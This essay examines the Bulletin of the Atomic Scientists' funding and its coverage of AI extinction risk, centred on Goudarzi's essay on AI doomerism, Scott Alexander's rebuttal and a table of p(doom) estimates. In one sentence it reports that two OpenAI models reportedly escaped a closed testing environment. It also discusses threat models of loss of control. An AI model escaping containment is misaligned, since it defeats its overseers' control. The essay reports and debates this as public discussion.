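The Bulletin's website links to its editorial independence policy. Such policies generally keep donors from choosing, reviewing or changing articles. They do less to limit donors' influence over the choice of subject, because a grant for a stated theme affects what a newsroom covers before any article is written. The grant page described the theme three months before the Bulletin announced the series in similar terms. The Bulletin may have proposed the theme itself, as grant applicants often do.

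The subject of the series offers some reassurance, since the Bulletin promised to examine corporate power, not to campaign about human extinction. But the Future of Life Institute has wider interests. Its newsletters have covered its own hub for AI lawsuits, a brief it filed in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI, and the backlash against Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. An organization in open conflict with AI companies can benefit from critical reporting on them even when the reporters never mention extinction. The series also covers only the people and organizations that develop AI, which leaves out advocacy groups that try to influence AI policy, including the institute.

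The articles show little sign that the institute steered them. Feldstein's article on the technology magnates appeared eight months before the grant page, and Dorsen's essay more than two years before it, so the Bulletin did not need the money to take up the subject. Hsu's first article also suggests that the institute did not dictate content. The institute had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, whereas Hsu's experts worried that American AI research would lose the people it needed. Sherman's doubts about export controls do not obviously serve the institute's cause either, since such controls are one of the main tools a government might use to contain a dangerous model.

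Two articles are a small sample, however, and readers cannot tell from published work what editors turned down. Goudarzi's essay *How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business* is stronger evidence of independence, because a funder devoted to extreme risks would have been unlikely to order it. People's World, a left-wing news site, carried the essay in October 2026.

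## How Goudarzi framed the dispute over AI and extinction

Goudarzi's essay on "AI doomerism", a hostile name for the belief that AI may wipe out humanity, was the bluntest of several pieces she wrote about that belief, beginning in May 2023. In most of them she gave more weight to the harm AI already does, and she distrusted the extinction warnings partly because so many came from the people who build the technology.

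### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, leading figures in AI published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) covered it for the Bulletin the same day. The signers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a retired professor often called a godfather of AI. More than 350 others signed. Two months earlier, over 1,000 people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

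Goudarzi sorted worries about AI into two groups. The first was "obvious effects", including misinformation, bias, plagiarism, copyright problems and political influence. The second was "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities", such as systems that develop human-like abilities and use them maliciously.

She then asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology that frightened them so much. She wrote that people can control AI, unlike a tsunami, and perhaps should put the brakes on if it causes existential worry. Alternatively, she suggested, the loudest voices might not be the ones describing AI's current abilities most clearly. She supported this with a tweet by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, bias and a polluted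 information ecosystem. She added that critics should act like the detectives in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo* and "remove their mask".

In posing her question, Goudarzi did not consider that a company's managers can fear a technology and still build it if they expect a less careful rival to build it first. That belief is convenient for the company, but it may still be sincere. Her question also applies poorly to Hinton, who had left Google that year and had no product to release.

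A week later, Mike Laws asked Mecklin about Goudarzi's story in a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), and said that she "sounded somewhat skeptical". Mecklin replied that she had simply reported the statement and mentioned that there were different "takes" on AI's dangers. Laws's description fits the story better, because Bender was the only outside expert whose reaction Goudarzi quoted, and Goudarzi expressed the doubt about the loudest voices in her own words. Mecklin was less interested in the signers' motives and thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the possible harms seriously and start managing the technology.

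Laws also asked whether AI developers who raise the alarm differ from the Manhattan Project veterans who founded the Bulletin. Mecklin did not answer directly. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, likened the moment to when atomic scientists warned the world about their own creation. He also said that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them.

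The comparison with the Bulletin's founders fits some signers better than others. The scientists who warned about the bomb had no company to promote, because the bomb belonged to the US government, whereas Altman was still running a company that sold AI. A researcher who speaks out after leaving such a company is much closer to the founders.

### The chatbot article

In the abstract of *Popping the chatbot hype balloon*, her article for the September 2023 issue, Goudarzi kept her two groups but dropped the mockery. The "concrete and tangible" concerns were that chatbots would repeat existing biases and discrimination on a large scale, harvest personal data and spread misinformation. She contrasted these with "more existential fears" of machines with human-like cognitive abilities. She proposed that people could judge both kinds of concern better if they understood how chatbots work and how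 much human labor and data go into them.

That is good advice for the concrete concerns. Developers train the model behind a chatbot to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, then pay people to write and rate sample answers. This explains where a chatbot gets its biases and why it might repeat personal information. The advice helps less with the existential fears, which are about abilities that later systems might gain, because knowing that a system learned by predicting text does not reveal how capable it can become.

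In May 2023, Goudarzi wrote that language models "aren't very good at innovating", and that they often make errors because they predict text from patterns without real understanding. By late 2026 the claim about innovation was wrong. An internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Whether or not the models understand anything, they can do original work. Goudarzi's advice not to believe an answer just because it sounds authoritative has held up better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers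 and on open-ended ones.

### The introduction of December 2025

Goudarzi was more neutral in the Bulletin's anniversary issue, where she was introducing other people's articles. She wrote that some people argue AI will soon be capable of human-level cognition, while others think that developers cannot scale up current systems that far and that the hype distracts from AI's "very real and immediate harms". She did not say which side was right. She quoted Abi Olvera, who wanted more varied research into AI's risks and benefits, as saying that nobody is certain how AI will influence the world.

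Goudarzi ended with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, whose article surveyed the risks from AI and from how experts and institutions react to it. He found "nowhere near a consensus view" on what the next decade of AI holds, called this disagreement a "radical uncertainty overlaid on our global future", and urged everyone to stay alert.

The two sides Goudarzi describes disagree about how capable AI will become, which is a different question from whether it will kill people. Someone could expect human-level AI and think it will be safe, or doubt that it is coming but still fear that terrorists will misuse weaker systems. Her summary also leaned slightly towards the skeptics, because it included their complaint about distraction but no matching complaint from the other side. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that experts have no shared view of the next ten years, a confident dismissal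 of extinction has as little support as a confident prediction of it.

### Coxon's resignation and the 2026 essay

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of it at OpenAI. Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence, according to *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

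Millions of people learned from the post that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, and an online panic followed, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported Coxon. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Fortune also mentioned a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They wrote it after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment.

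*How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business* (Goudarzi, 2026) starts from Coxon's resignation, which Goudarzi described as the latest of several public departures by worried employees. She cited Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and noted that former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic itself out of similar concerns. People's World published the essay on October 8, but Goudarzi referred to the September resignation as "earlier this month", so she probably wrote the essay in September and may have first published it elsewhere that month.

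Goudarzi made two main claims, at first attributing both to critics. One is that warnings of extinction from AI lack a scientific foundation, since there is no established path from today's systems to ones that surpass the smartest humans, and no scientific way to calculate the chance that such systems would destroy humanity. The other is that the "doomer narrative" has increasingly overshadowed more immediate risks while boosting the companies whose products it portrays as dangerously powerful.

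As part of her case, Goudarzi traced Coxon's fear to effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with one's resources, and to longtermism, which gives moral priority to protecting future people. Both have ties to the rationalist community, and Coxon confirmed on X that he had associated with rationalists for almost a decade. He did not respond to her request for comment. She also quoted Will MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, who compared writing a constitution for an AI's character to "writing instructions to god". Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute told her that these people believe in the coming of an "almighty powerful AI god" that will bring either destruction or utopia.

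This history may explain why AI researchers talk about extinction so much, but it cannot show that they are wrong. Religious language is equally poor evidence that they are wrong, since people also described the atomic bomb in religious terms.

### Whether the warnings help the companies

David Widder, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told Goudarzi that a frightening message could be profitable. A company that says its product is powerful enough to end humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Widder called this "capitalizing on fear to sell things, or at least to garner investment".

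Several writers made the same argument that month. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Bender, whom Goudarzi had quoted in 2023, was still making a related case. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) described AI's doomsayers and promoters as two sides of one coin, because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. The Bulletin had also published an excerpt from Bender and Alex Hanna's book on May 30, 2025, exactly two years after Goudarzi's story, according to a list of publications at the University of Washington.

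The sales argument is plausible, but these writers offered little evidence of how large the effect is. Investors have put a lot of money into AI during years of dire warnings, but they might have done so anyway because the products were improving and selling. The warnings are also a considerable risk for a company that only wants to attract money, because they can prompt calls for regulation. After Coxon's post, people urged one another to call their legislators. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) concluded from the latest reports that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

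Coxon is a particularly poor example of a salesman because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, as Fortune (2026) noted in an otherwise critical article. Anthropic might still have benefited from the publicity, but Coxon no longer had a financial reason to want that.

The complaint about distraction is separate, because a warning could draw attention away from present harms without making anyone money. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC much the same in May 2026, naming environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

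The Bulletin's priorities make this argument about distraction difficult for one of its editors. In 2022 Mecklin said that the magazine covered "the most important things first", because without attention to existential threats there would be no civilization left in which other issues could matter. By that rule, the Bulletin should put extinction ahead of biased algorithms if the danger is real, but covering it would waste readers' time if the danger is imaginary. The complaint therefore depends heavily on whether the warnings are true.

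### Scott Alexander's reply

The fullest answer to the commercial explanation came a week after People's World published Goudarzi's essay. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger with a large following among rationalists, addressed "cynical commentators" in general. He described three motives they attribute to AI companies: advertising their products' power, distracting the public from near-term harms, and regulatory capture. He thought regulatory capture was the most popular theory. It holds that companies want to persuade the government that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with AI, so that it bans their competitors. Alexander considered all three theories clearly false.

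His first argument was that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. He added that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of AI's three "godfathers", began warning the public in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

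Alexander also listed people who had left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI safety nonprofit.

The survey is Alexander's best evidence against Goudarzi's account of where the fear comes from, because it suggests the concern is common well beyond effective altruism. But the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Hinton is also less independent than Alexander implied, since he worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely.

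Alexander's second argument was that company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, debated the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an "arms race" in which competing companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

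If Hedley remembered this correctly, at least one executive focused on money saw no commercial value in the safety plan. Altman's record is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence, but he wrote this shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

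The third argument was that such corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is persuasive against a deliberate scheme, since a company that tells lawmakers its product may kill everyone gives them a reason to ban it. But companies could still benefit from the warnings without having planned to. People who think AI could end the world also tend to think it could transform the economy, and both beliefs could lead them to found an AI company and help them impress investors.

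Alexander therefore argued more effectively against the idea of a plot than against Goudarzi's headline, which says only that doomerism is "good for big business". Amodei's sincerity in 2013 doesn't show whether Anthropic profits from his warnings in 2026. Widder came closer than the headline to alleging a motive.

### Whether the warnings are true

Goudarzi's title joins two questions, "bad science" and "good for big business", but evidence about one does very little to settle the other. A company can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do when people fear fire, which is a real danger. Someone can also sincerely give a false warning and lose a great deal of money by it.

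In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030 and thought that constant talk of such "fantasies" had made matters worse. He still defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his post as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

Goudarzi's strongest point on the science was about *p(doom)*, slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will bring disaster. She wrote that it was unclear how Amodei and Hubinger had arrived at their figures. Hinton made a similar point, though he gives an estimate of his own. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he said that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

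| Person | Estimate | What it refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | *p(doom)* | Axios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone | Alexander |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Doom shortly after human-level AI | Alexander |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Around 20% | *p(doom)* | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | *p(doom)* | Axios |
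| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | Fortune |

The estimates differ partly because they refer to different events. Hubinger's had a deadline, Christiano's covered the period after human-level AI arrives, and a "catastrophic outcome" need not kill everyone. Goudarzi nevertheless presented Amodei's 25 percent as the probability that AI would destroy humankind.

Her objection is a good reason to ignore the exact figures, but not to think the true risk is low. Nobody has a scientific method that produces 1 percent either. The Bulletin itself relies on expert judgment to set the Doomsday Clock. Those experts have firmer evidence about nuclear risk, because nuclear weapons exist and the United States has used them in war, whereas the AI systems that Coxon fears do not exist yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that current systems could not cause humanity to lose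 control, according to Axios, but Coxon's prediction was about systems that companies would build by the end of the decade.
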